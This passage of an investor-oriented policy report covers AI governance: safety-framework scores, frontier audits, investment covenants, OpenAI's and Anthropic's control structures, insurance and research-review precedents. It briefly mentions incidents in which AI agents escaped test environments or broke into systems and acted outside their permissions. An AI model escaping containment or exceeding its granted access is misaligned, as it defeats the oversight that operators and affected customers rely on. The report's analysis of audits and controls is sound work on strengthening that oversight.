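The last column matters because a developer could fairly object that nuclear safety took decades to develop and that nobody yet knows how to meet the same standard for AI. That may explain much of the gap between 54% and 100%, but not the gap between 18% and 54%, because at least one competitor has already made each of the missing promises. Governance has the most room for improvement, and improving it probably requires the least new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

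All twelve scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept, and most scored near zero for looking for dangers they hadn't already listed. The second weakness matters especially to a sponsor thinking ten years ahead, because the harm that matters in 2036 may not be on anyone's list today.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, so a score of 34% doesn't measure how safe a company is. A careful company with a short policy could score lower than a careless company with a well-written one. The scoring standard comes largely from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also helped write this one, and other experts might choose different weights. Some of the scores are already out of date because Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause.

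Vague promises are also hard to enforce. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it had complied and blamed ambiguous language in its own framework, as Fortune (2026) reported. The law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is also small for a frontier developer such as Anthropic, which took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

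The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers other safety practices as well as written policies. An edition that Stelling and colleagues describe had 33 indicators in six areas. The summer 2026 edition still found gaps in large developers' frameworks. The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so it has firm views about the companies it grades, which is a reason to read its evidence as well as its grades.

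The two ratings measure different things, so averaging them would obscure what each one shows. A sponsor will learn more by asking the developer about a single low score. If a developer scores zero on internal audit, for example, the sponsor can ask who inside the company checks the safety team's work. Neither rating covers a business as small as the maintenance company, but the manager can look up the developer of the model that the business's agents use.

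### What an audit can add

Only someone with access to a developer's records can check whether the developer keeps its promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits in which outside experts verify a developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices. The auditors would interview staff and see confidential material, such as training processes and governance records, then publish their conclusions without revealing that material.

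The proposal has four assurance levels, so that a reader can tell how much an audit's conclusions depend on trusting the company.

| Level | What the auditors do | Whether it is possible now |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely largely on what the company provides, and can speak mainly about a particular system | Yes; it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
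| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted across systems, staff and procedures | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers. An audit at that level might well have missed the July incidents if it had examined only released products, because the incidents came from internal tests, mostly with unreleased models. A second-level audit would have had a better chance of catching them, because an auditor assessing the whole company could have asked how it knew that its test environments had no way out and whether anyone read the records afterwards.

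Irregular, an independent firm, was running the tests, but nobody had asked it to audit them, and it missed the open internet connection just as Anthropic did. A sponsor who hears that "third parties test our models" should ask whether anyone also audits those tests.

Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. A single audit before investing would therefore give little lasting protection to a fund that plans to hold its shares for seven years.

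The proposed audits might also miss some long-run consequences. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. A thorough auditor might count hospitals' loss of technicians as a social effect, but nothing on that list makes this likely, and concentrated power fits the list even less well. A sponsor that cares about either should ask for the audit to cover it explicitly when the auditor and the company agree on the scope.

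### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Developers would normally pay for their own audits, which gives an auditor a reason to please them. By the earlier formula, if the auditor would find a serious fault seven times in ten but keeps quiet about half of those findings to win more work, the chance of a fault after a clean report rises from 7% to 14%. The sponsor can't tell from a clean report whether the auditor has kept quiet about a fault.

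Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit jobs and the industry. Standard terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient firm. They also want to test ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Another body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as an American regulator oversees the firms that audit listed companies. They suggest investors help pay for research on audit quality, which would cost each sponsor little if many contributed.

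Some of the people behind this proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from more demand for audits. Their experience makes them well qualified to say what access an auditor needs, but they are less impartial on whether every frontier developer should have to buy an audit.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes going further than audits. Its legislative principles, as described in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), include evaluators who work inside a developer with access like that of its employees. These evaluators might have heard about OpenAI's escaped agents in May, when a few staff already knew. But they might also grow fond of their colleagues and stop asking awkward questions, so they would need an employer outside the company and the right to report problems to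 someone other than its managers.

Whoever conducts the audit, a sponsor should ask which versions the auditor examined, what the company refused to show, who paid, and what changed between the draft and the final report. Companies may have good reasons to keep parts of a report secret, but a large investor can often read all of it under a confidentiality agreement. A company that won't allow that should explain why.

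### A review of the maintenance company

The fictional fund doesn't need a frontier audit. Two engineers could examine the maintenance company in about three weeks if they had its logs, its lists of permissions and time with its staff. They would search every log for actions that no customer had approved, compare the listed permissions with those the agents actually have, and ask the technician on duty to halt the agents on a test system.

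If the fund hires the engineers, they won't depend on the company for their next job. But the manager may already want the deal and prefer engineers who won't spoil it. It would be better for one of the hospitals to choose the engineers and the fund to pay them, since the hospital has the most to lose from a lenient review. The hospital should get the same report as the fund.

Suppose the engineers find that the agents at eleven hospitals all use the same password, so anyone who stole it could get into all eleven. The founders had set it up that way for their first two customers and forgotten to change it. The company can give each hospital its own password within a day, and the engineers can confirm the change before the fund pays, but they can't confirm that the company will do the same for its twelfth customer, or that the next version of the agents will respect the same limits as this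 one. The fund would need the right to send the engineers back after it invests to check those things.

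## Writing safety conditions into an investment

The engineers who found the shared password can return next year only if the maintenance company agrees in writing, which it is most likely to do before the fictional fund pays. Most promises in investment contracts protect the investor's money. To protect anyone else, the manager has to change what the company promises and what happens if it breaks a promise.

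### What each instrument can do

| Instrument | How it binds the company | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in tranches | The next payment comes only after the company meets a condition | The sponsor has no hold after the last payment |
| Covenant | A breach gives the sponsor a remedy stated in the contract | The remedy would hurt the sponsor too, so it forgives the breach |
| Information rights and incident notice | The company must report failures by a deadline | Nobody at the company notices the failure |
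| Board seat | The sponsor's director votes on major decisions and sees internal papers | The other directors outvote that director |
| Veto | The company needs the sponsor's consent for certain actions | The sponsor profits by consenting |
| Public benefit status | Directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit | Directors choose how much weight to give it |
| Trust that elects directors | People with no financial stake choose part of the board | The trustees know too little, or someone can overrule them |
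| Required insurance | The company must stay insured, and the insurer may inspect it | The policy excludes AI or pays too little |

The stated remedy matters a great deal when a covenant protects outsiders, because a court normally makes a party that breaks a contract pay for the other party's loss. If a bad repair closes a hospital ward, the fund may have lost nothing, so it could win its case and still receive almost nothing. Demanding the $30 million back wouldn't help much, because a start-up will have spent it. The contract could instead require the company to suspend automatic repairs until an engineer confirms that the problem is fixed.

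The fund's covenants usually end when the fund sells its shares, so the manager should ask the company to put its most important promises in its contracts with the hospitals as well. Promises made there last as long as the hospitals remain customers.

What founders must report depends on how the contract defines an incident. A duty to report "security breaches" would not have covered the repair that stopped one hospital's appointment reminders for nine days. A better definition would include any repair that damages a system for more than an hour and any action outside a customer's permissions. Because founders can't report what they haven't noticed, the contract should also require a weekly search of the logs. Founders should notify the hospital at the same time as the fund, because the fund might prefer not to know about a fault it would have to disclose when selling its shares.

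A director the fund appoints owes legal duties to the company and its shareholders as a whole, so that director usually can't warn a hospital about a fault the board discussed in confidence. It can also be hard to tell afterwards what a board seat achieved, as with Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board.

Venture investors often hold vetoes over selling the company or issuing shares that rank above their own. The fund could add a veto over letting agents install repairs at power companies without a technician. But the $600 million it hopes for may depend on those customers, so it would be tempted to consent too early. The contract could bar the fund from consenting until a power company has shut off every agent and kept running for a day.

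Public benefit status is easy to get but weak by itself. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation can pursue shareholders' financial interests alongside a public mission and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue directors for ignoring the mission, and in a private company they need at least 2% of the shares. The fund could sue with its 10%, but a hospital couldn't. A majority of shareholders can usually vote to give up the status.

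Such companies must also report to shareholders on their public purpose at least every two years. Anthropic has published a *Public Benefit Report* (2026) and promises to publish one every year. But Anthropic assessed its own progress in the report, and the closing commentary comes from a trust it created.

### Holding back part of the money

Suppose the fund pays the maintenance company $20 million at signing and holds back $10 million until it passes an outside review. Passing honestly would cost the company $1 million for the testing and redesign from the earlier example, plus another $1 million in fees and delayed sales. It could instead cheat, perhaps by giving hospitals a shut-off switch that works only during the drill. If the reviewers caught it, it would lose the $10 million payment. It would keep the shares that the payment would have bought, but raising money elsewhere after a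 failed review would be slow and expensive. Suppose getting caught would cost it $8 million overall.

A company that cares only about money complies if

p × L > c

The company complies when p, its chance of being caught, is above c/L, where c is the cost of complying and L is what the company loses if caught. Here c/L is 2/8, or 25%.

If the outside engineer from the earlier example catches cheating seven times in ten, cheating saves the company $2 million but costs it an expected $5.6 million, so it complies. If an auditor keeps quiet about half of those findings, the chance of being caught is 35%, which is still enough to deter cheating. But if the fund relied on the founders' word, which would reveal a problem only one time in ten, the expected cost would be $0.8 million, and the company would gain by cheating.

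If a rival fund is ready to supply the $10 million without a review, losing the payment would cost the company only a few weeks' delay, worth perhaps $1 million. The chance of being caught would then have to exceed 200% to deter cheating. No amount of monitoring is enough, because even a company certain to be caught would save a net $1 million by cheating.

The fund can also weaken its own condition by paying even when the founders fail to meet it. If the founders think it would do so half of the time, their expected loss when caught falls to $4 million.

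| Situation | Cost of complying | Loss if caught | Chance of being caught must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other funder | $2 million | $8 million | 25% |
| No other funder, but the fund gives in half the time | $2 million | $4 million | 50% |
| Rival ready | $2 million | $1 million | 200% (impossible) |
| Rival ready, and the fund pays $1.5 million of the cost | $0.5 million | $1 million | 50% |

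Paying part of the cost can therefore work where closer monitoring can't. The fund could also persuade the rival to set the same condition. Or it could ask hospitals to require the review before they buy, because a company can replace one investor's money more easily than all its customers.

If the contract calls for a "satisfactory" review, the founders may fear that the fund will use a minor fault to renegotiate the price. The contract should name the reviewer, the tests and the deadline, and let the reviewer decide whether the company has passed. A company that fails without cheating should have perhaps 60 days to fix the problem and try again. If honest failure were penalized as heavily as cheating, the founders would have more reason to hide faults.

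The review covers only the version of the agents that exists at the time, so the contract needs other terms for later years. For the maintenance company, those terms might be as follows.

| Promise | How the fund checks it | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital can stop all its agents within five minutes | The hospital runs a drill twice a year | Automatic repairs stop there until a drill succeeds |
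| A new kind of repair runs at one customer for a week before any other gets it | Engineers search the repair logs | Technicians approve every repair for three months |
| The company reports incidents to the fund and affected customers within 72 hours | Engineers compare the logs with customers' requests for help | The company pays for a full search of its logs |
| Engineers test the agents again before the company changes their model | The fund compares test dates with release dates | The company returns to the old model |

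These remedies would cost the company sales, so it has a reason to keep its promises after the last tranche. They would also reduce the value of the fund's shares, which may make the manager reluctant to enforce them. Giving the hospitals the same rights would help, since they don't own shares in the company.

### Safety terms in real AI financings

No publicly known financing deal for a frontier developer appears to make money depend on a safety test. Anthropic's October 2026 stock-market filing gives the best view of what developers' financing contracts contain, because the company had to attach many of them as exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes terms that mostly concern chips, computing capacity and revenue.

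The chip company Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest if issued in normal conditions and 13% if issued during a "Breach Period". Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Amazon's funding depends on units of computing capacity. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) adds that the chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips.

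Anthropic redacted large parts of these contracts, so they could contain safety terms that outsiders cannot see. But the rules allow a company to withhold only details that it considers confidential and immaterial to investors, so Anthropic would have had to judge any hidden safety term too minor to matter to them.

These contracts still show that large investors will attach detailed conditions to their money when doing so serves their business. A sponsor could use the same structure for safety. For example, a lender could raise a developer's interest rate from 9% to 13% if it misses a promised audit, which would cost the developer $40 million a year on each $1 billion of debt.

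Conditions on an investment can also disappear. When Anthropic listed its shares in November, Google bought about $10 billion of stock and AMD bought $2.5 billion. Zinner explains that these purchases counted towards money the two companies had already promised to invest if Anthropic met certain conditions. Anthropic received the money at once and no longer had to meet those conditions to get it.

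### OpenAI's board and its investors

OpenAI tried to protect its mission through its structure. When the non-profit created a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to the non-profit. The non-profit's board controlled the new company, and investors had no vote on its members.

The cap applied only to enormous returns. The fictional fund hopes to turn $30 million into $600 million, 20 times its money, while a cap of 100 times would let it collect up to $3 billion. Such a cap could mean that an extraordinary fortune is shared, but it would do little to make an investor more patient before returns reached that level.

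The main test of the board's control came on 17 November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board, and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. It couldn't reverse the dismissal, but within three days it had offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave.

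Other investors also pushed for Altman's return. The venture firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion for OpenAI. Many employees therefore stood to lose a lot of money if the company fell apart. Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in 2024.

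The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not make the staff stay. Like the rival fund in the tranche example, Microsoft's offer made it easy to defy the board. The crisis is weaker evidence of what investors would do if a board stopped a dangerous model. According to OpenAI's summary of a review by a law firm it hired, worries about product safety had not prompted the dismissal.

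The dismissal and return "kicked off the company's effort to restructure", according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Investors wanted ordinary shares without a profit cap. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round that included a tranche with a strong condition in the investors' favor: the round could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

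OpenAI first proposed to end the non-profit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes how the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. Under the deal they accepted in October 2025, the profit-making arm became a public benefit corporation and the profit cap ended. The non-profit received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%.

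The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) reads much like a set of covenants. The table lists some of its terms, most of which Delaware also announced.

| Condition | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|
| The non-profit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | All but two of the non-profit's directors may also sit on the company's board |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' money | Someone must first recognise a decision as a safety matter |
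| The non-profit's safety committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds allow it | Nothing obliges the committee to halt one |
| The committee's chair attends the company's board meetings and receives its papers | The chair may learn only what the company's directors learn |
| California gets 21 days' notice before the non-profit agrees to a change of control or mission | The state can go to court but has no veto |

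A court in San Francisco would settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise a campaign against the restructuring, called the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Another critic, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, said the non-profit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

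The Hugging Face break-in, nine months after the agreement, supports part of that doubt. A committee that can halt a release needs someone to tell it about problems that senior managers have missed.

The attorneys general got these terms because OpenAI couldn't seek approval from a more lenient attorney general instead. Without their approval, it risked a long court fight, missing a deadline and losing half of the SoftBank round. No single investor in a popular developer has that much power.

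### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a single Class T share, which earns no money but lets the trust elect four of the seven directors. It gained this power gradually, as the company passed milestones based on time and funding. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

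The trust influences Anthropic mainly through the directors it picks. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that before the listing, the trust also had a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

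The right to appoint a majority of directors also doesn't guarantee a majority on the board. As of early October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties. The trust could restore its majority by filling the seat, but until then its directors could not outvote the others.

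The founders increased their voting power when Anthropic listed its shares. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic had asked its shareholders to approve the change. The change gave a company owned by the seven founders a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Private investors had elected one of those three before the listing, but they no longer have a reserved seat.

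According to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share of the vote follows the split among ordinary shareholders. They lose that share once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

| Group | What it can decide | Who or what can stop it |
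|---|---|---|
| Founders | Three directors and most shareholder votes | Disagreement among themselves, or too many departures |
| Trust | Four directors | Founders and employees acting together |
| Employees other than founders | Certain limited matters, through Class E shares | They lose these shares if they join a rival |
| Public shareholders | The outcome when the founders deadlock | The founders' 50.1% |
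| Google, Amazon and other business partners | Nothing on general matters; their shares have no vote | They must rely on their contracts |

If every public shareholder voted for an outside audit and the founders voted against it, the proposal would lose by 50.1% to 49.9%. The trust could replace its four directors with people who would order the audit, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees support them.

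The structure therefore protects Anthropic's mission better against impatient investors than against its founders. That may suit a sponsor who trusts the founders and worries about the stock market, but it offers less to one who thinks the founders might race their rivals, at least until enough founders leave. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. Its four current trustees come from global health, national security, central banking and physics, so they would probably need technical help to judge whether a model was safe.

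Until recently, outsiders could not check much of this. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reported on 22 October that the trust's rules were still undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic included the trust agreement in its filing. A sponsor should read such an agreement before investing, starting with the clause that lets someone change it.

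Anthropic (2026) announced that seven of its suppliers, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had bought $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the listing. Zinner points out that their supply and financing contracts give them rights that their shares don't, though there is no sign that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

### What insurers will cover

An investor can require a company to insure itself against harm to outsiders, but some insurers are moving to limit their cover for AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from certain policies. Berkley's wording would exclude claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said at the time that it had no plans to use its exclusion. Since January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American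 insurers use, has also offered forms that let an insurer exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

Other insurers sell AI cover after examining the product. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses a model before insuring it and covers losses if the model later performs much worse than it did in the assessment. AIUC, a start-up that launched in 2025, ties its cover for AI agents to an audit against its own standard.

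An insurer that audits its customers has a better reason to be strict than an auditor who only collects a fee, because the insurer has to pay for damage from faults it misses. But it pays only up to the policy's limit, so it has little reason to look for much larger disasters. The maintenance company's policy stops at $20 million. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that even OpenAI had cover of at most $300 million for new AI risks, and one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 3% of the $10 billion disaster in the fictional deal.

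Insurers can cover many separate accidents much more easily than one accident that hits everyone. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a $10 million loss. The expected total loss is $100 million. If the losses are independent, $200 million would be enough to pay all the claims more than 99% of the time. But if one bad repair would hit every hospital at once, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer needs about 50 times as much money in reserve.

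Software failures can spread in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10% to 20%.

Even after decades of experience with nuclear power, private insurance covers only part of the risk. The operator of an American nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund of about $16 billion. If that isn't enough, the government has to decide who pays the rest. AI developers have no comparable fund, and an AI catastrophe could cost far more than $16 billion.

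Required insurance is therefore most useful for moderate harm. The manager should ask for a policy that explicitly covers damage from the agents' repairs and a copy of the insurer's inspection report. The company should also have to tell the fund and its customers if the insurer cancels the policy or adds an exclusion. Limits on how far a bad repair can spread are still necessary.

### Terms for different kinds of deal

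| Deal | Terms that suit it | Terms that suit it less well |
|---|---|---|
| Early venture round | Tranches, incident notice, one or two vetoes, promises to customers | A trust that elects directors |
| Late round for a large developer | Shared conditions from several investors, audit rights, protection for existing safeguards | A condition that only one investor sets |
| Loan for a data centre | Covenants, incident notice, insurance, higher interest after a breach | Board seats and vetoes over research |

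An early investor can ask for the most, but should focus on a few terms because a company with 40 staff can't manage dozens. Setting up a trust would mean spending time, and money on lawyers, that such a company could better spend on a shut-off switch. But the founders could agree to consider a trust before the company grows large, while they still hold most of the votes.

In a late round, several large investors would have to set the same condition, or the developer could take money from whoever asks for least. Investors may achieve more by protecting existing safeguards than by demanding new ones. For example, they could require the developer to give 30 days' notice, with reasons, before it weakens its safety policy. This would be easy for the developer to accept, so modest pressure might be enough. If the company is about to go public, investors should check which of their rights will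 survive, since private investors' board seats and vetoes often end at the listing.

When a lender finances a data centre, the borrower may own only the building and the chips, while the developer that rents them decides which models to train. The lender would therefore have to require the borrower to put safety terms in the lease, such as an annual audit and notice of serious incidents. Declaring a default over a missed audit would be drastic and would endanger the lender's own money, so raising the interest rate is a more credible threat.

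That rise would have to be large to matter. One extra percentage point on a $5 billion loan costs $50 million a year. Anthropic took in that much about every six and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026. The lender has more leverage during construction, when it usually pays out the loan in stages. It could withhold the next payment until the developer completes its audit, though the lender also loses if the data centre is left half built.

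## Grants and loans that depend on a prior review

Some funders have someone examine a project's wider consequences before they pay anything. If a lender instead waits until a data centre is half built to insist on an audit, it will hurt itself by withholding the money. A university, the US government and a group of banks have each used such reviews for years, and their records show what the reviews can achieve and how applicants get around them.

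### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

American universities already have institutional review boards, which protect people who take part in research. But under federal rules, these boards should not consider the "possible long-range effects" of applying what researchers learn. For example, a board reviewing a study of an AI tutor could consider the risks to the pupils who test it, but not what happens to teachers if schools buy it.

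Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill this gap. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year, when it worked with a Stanford institute that gives grants for AI research. Applicants send a statement of at least a page with their proposal, describing the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and what they will do about each risk. Applicants are also instructed to consider what happens if a company they don't control copies the work, which is a good question for any sponsor who cares about effects ten years away.

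The institute judges the science first and sends the review panel only the proposals it wants to fund. At least two professors read each one, usually one who knows the field and one from a different discipline, such as philosophy or history. They write comments and score their concern from one to five. The applicants see only the comments. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It approves some and asks other applicants for a written reply, sometimes more than once. The institute releases the money when the panel has finished. The panel can recommend refusing a grant, but the institute decides.

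One team planned an AI tutor, and the panel asked what would make it help teachers instead of replacing them. The team promised to design it for classrooms with a teacher present. Another team wanted to use sensors to measure stress at work, and the panel worried that employers would use them to watch their staff. The team promised to explain its privacy features in every paper it published. The panel accepted this, although the promise wouldn't stop an employer from buying a version without those features.

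Early applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began requiring applicants to say how they would reduce it. Founders seeking investment would probably also argue that their risks are unlikely, and a fund could set the same requirement.

### What the first-year study found

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the small ones to reply, and eventually supported all 41 proposals. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the researchers who led the small projects and got answers from 23 of the 35. They also interviewed 16 researchers and compared the applicants' statements with the panel's comments. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives the confidence intervals in this table.

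| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Small projects where the panel raised a risk the applicants had left out | 26 of 35 |
| Survey respondents willing to go through the review again | 100% (95% confidence interval 87% to 100%) |
| Survey respondents who said it influenced their project's design | 58% (37% to 77%) |
| Interviewees who could name a specific change they had made | 4 of 16 |

The first result is the most useful because it comes from documents and doesn't depend on anyone's memory or politeness. It suggests that two outside readers will usually find something the applicants missed, but it doesn't show whether what they find is important.

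The last two results differ partly because naming a change is harder than agreeing that the review had some influence. Six interviewees also said their projects were too young to tell. One of the four who named a change had considered rebuilding the whole project around privacy.

Much of the benefit may come from writing the statement. Of the 20 survey respondents whose projects the panel approved without a reply, 11 still said the review had influenced their design. One engineer described a team that set aside two hours to think of bad uses for its technology, so that the panel wouldn't embarrass the team by pointing out those uses.

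The study had no comparison group and didn't measure what researchers thought before the review. Some had applied for the grant because it included the review, so they were probably more interested in ethics than most.

More importantly, the study measured what researchers said a few months later, not whether their work did less harm. A study of harm would need far more projects. Suppose one project in 100 eventually does serious harm and the review halves that rate. Among 41 projects, the expected number of harmful ones would fall from about 0.4 to 0.2, too small a difference to detect.

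### After five years

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals for more than $67 million of research, an average of about $420,000 each. Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that funds the AI grants, reported the most common risks in a letter to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research. Bias came up in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60% and loss of privacy in 45%. Loss of control and concentrated power were not among the seven most common risks. Their absence may be reasonable for small university projects, but a sponsor worried about either risk should add it to the form.

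The form is now more detailed because researchers in the first year started with a blank page and wanted more guidance. It includes questions about whose interests a project leaves out and what could go wrong if the tool fails in use.

One team was developing an AI system to predict the toxicity of new chemicals. Its members realised from an example on the form that someone could use the system to find poisons. They promised to monitor its use, but the panel wanted more. After consulting policymakers, companies and other scientists, the team decided that existing guidance was inadequate and came back to the panel for help. This led the panel to develop its own guidance on misuse of AI in biomedicine. The organisers chose this example, but it is better evidence of influence than a survey answer, because the team did a lot of work that nobody had required.

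If no practical safeguard is enough, the panel tells the team why the risks outweigh the benefits and informs the funder. The letter gives no count of such cases.

The review has been hard to expand. Four of its organisers wrote in *Looking Beyond the IRB* (Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, 2025) that reviewing hundreds or thousands of proposals takes a great deal of professors' time and can delay grants. They also worry that a larger review would become a perfunctory checklist. In the first year, Bernstein and colleagues estimated that staff could clear about half of the proposals before a professor read them. That would save time, but staff would need to recognise unfamiliar risks from short descriptions.

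### US funding for risky biological research

In biology, the US government has gone further and refused to fund some research. In October 2014 it paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after setting up a review for such proposals at the health department. In May 2025, shortly before a broader 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended funding for this kind of research and called for stricter rules within months.

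Reason (2025) reported in September of that year that the deadlines for those rules had passed without a new policy, and that there were signs the National Institutes of Health was still funding risky work on viruses. The government published the policy in July 2026.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous and could seriously harm society. If a project might do this but isn't expected to, an agency can fund it only after an independent national body has reviewed it.

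1. The lead scientist declares in writing whether the project falls into either group, and the institution certifies the answer.
2. If the project might be dangerous, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh its risks and benefits and plan how to keep it safe.
3. The national body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, or within 30 days for emergencies and national security.
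4. The funding agency decides.

The scientist must stop work if the risk increases later, and must report within 24 hours if the project may now fall under the ban. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and up to five years of future funding.

The system depends heavily on honest declarations. The national body may check up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. If it checks a full quarter, and a check exposes a false answer seven times in ten, a scientist who lies has about a 17.5% chance of getting caught. Suppose an honest answer would cost a laboratory a $1 million project, and a five-year ban for lying would cost it $10 million. Lying then has an expected cost of $1.75 million, which is more than the cost of answering honestly. If the body checked only one answer in 20, the expected cost would fall to $350,000, and lying would be cheaper.

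*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier policies relied largely on a list of pathogens, while the new one is based on what the research could lead to. A list is easy to apply but misses new dangers. Judging research by its possible consequences can catch them, but honest scientists may disagree about what those consequences are. A sponsor of AI faces the same choice between listing dangerous products and asking founders to judge what theirs could do.

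The White House's high-risk life sciences policy covers any plan to make dangerous organisms designed with AI. It doesn't ban AI work that only designs them on a computer, unless the work involves certain foreign countries or institutions. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will set up a group to monitor such AI research.

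A review can also be too strict. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that experts fear the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for new diseases. That harm would be hard to see because it would include treatments that scientists never developed.

The 2025 suspension continues until the national body is working and the agencies have written their own rules. The policy gives the agencies about six months, until January 2027, to write them. Researchers have therefore gone well over a year without a working way to get approval. A fund that announces a review before it has reviewers would create the same problem for founders.

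### The Equator Principles

Ten banks launched the Equator Principles in 2003 to deal with the effects of dams, mines, pipelines and other large projects. The current version, Equator Principles (2020), covers project finance (loans that fund a single project and are repaid from its income) for projects that cost at least $10 million, and some large corporate loans that mostly fund a single project. The bank puts each project in one of three categories. The last column of the table below applies these categories to AI products.

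| Category | Possible harm | What the bank requires | AI product that might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Serious and varied, irreversible or unprecedented | Full assessment, review by an independent consultant, outside monitoring during the loan | Agents that change a power company's software |
| B | Limited, mostly local and reversible | Assessment and monitoring that depend on the risk | A tool that suggests hospital rotas for staff to approve |
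| C | Little or none | Usually no more than a limited assessment | A program that writes advertisements |

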